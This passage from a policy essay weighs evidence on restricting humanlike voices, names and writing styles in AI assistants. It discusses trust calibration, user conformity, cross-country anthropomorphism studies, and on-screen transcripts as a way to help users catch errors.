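Regulators could go further and limit humanlike voices, names or ways of writing. Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022), in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, argue for less humanlike assistants where users could lose money, such as in shopping or banking. They cite a study in which people were more likely to share banking details with a chatbot that had a human-sounding name. They suggest letting users choose an openly synthetic voice, having the assistant ask why they want a product before it orders one, and showing the alternatives on a screen. They did not test these proposals.

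Xiao and colleagues make the opposite case, pointing out that familiar language takes less effort to use. They cite research in which humanlike systems helped patients follow medical advice and made legal tools accessible to people without legal training. These benefits matter most for people who struggle with search engines or forms. Someone who can't read well may depend on a voice assistant, and may stop using it if the voice is unpleasant.

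Humanlike design could also help people accept good advice. Even when the models in Bean and colleagues' medical trial had the correct answer, participants often didn't benefit, partly because they didn't accept it. If a warmer manner increased RAIR and lowered RSR by the same amount, users would benefit whenever the assistant was right in more than half of its disagreements with them. But the experiments that found no reliable effect of humanlike cues on conformity weaken this argument as much as they weaken the case for a ban, because a friendly manner that doesn't make people follow wrong answers probably doesn't make them follow right ones.

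Designers also have only limited control over how human an assistant seems. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports an experiment with about 2,400 people in several countries. Participants found the most humanlike chatbot slightly more human than the least humanlike one, but not more competent or intelligent. The difference was not significant in Egypt, India or Japan. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), differences among eight designs of a financial chatbot explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human it seemed, and writing style had the largest effect. A ban on names and portraits would therefore leave the most important cue, a conversational style, in place. Banning that too would remove much of what makes assistants easy to use.

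Xiao and colleagues propose a compromise in which designers match humanlike cues to the system's competence, much as Moore argues for giving limited assistants robotic voices. This is hard to apply to a general assistant, which may be excellent at arithmetic and unreliable on local election rules, because one voice can't signal both. Expressing doubt about individual answers is more precise, and a humanlike voice may even help. Dubiel and colleagues prefer less humanlike assistants, but they suggest that hesitations and drawn-out syllables could signal to listeners that an answer is uncertain.

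The evidence supports the suggestion to show spoken results on a screen better than it supports changing the voice. Gaiser and Utz, like Anderl and colleagues, found that people overlook more errors when they listen than when they read. A transcript with links would let users reread and check an answer, and they could still keep a natural voice if they like one. Nobody has yet tested whether a transcript makes users less likely to give up a right answer.
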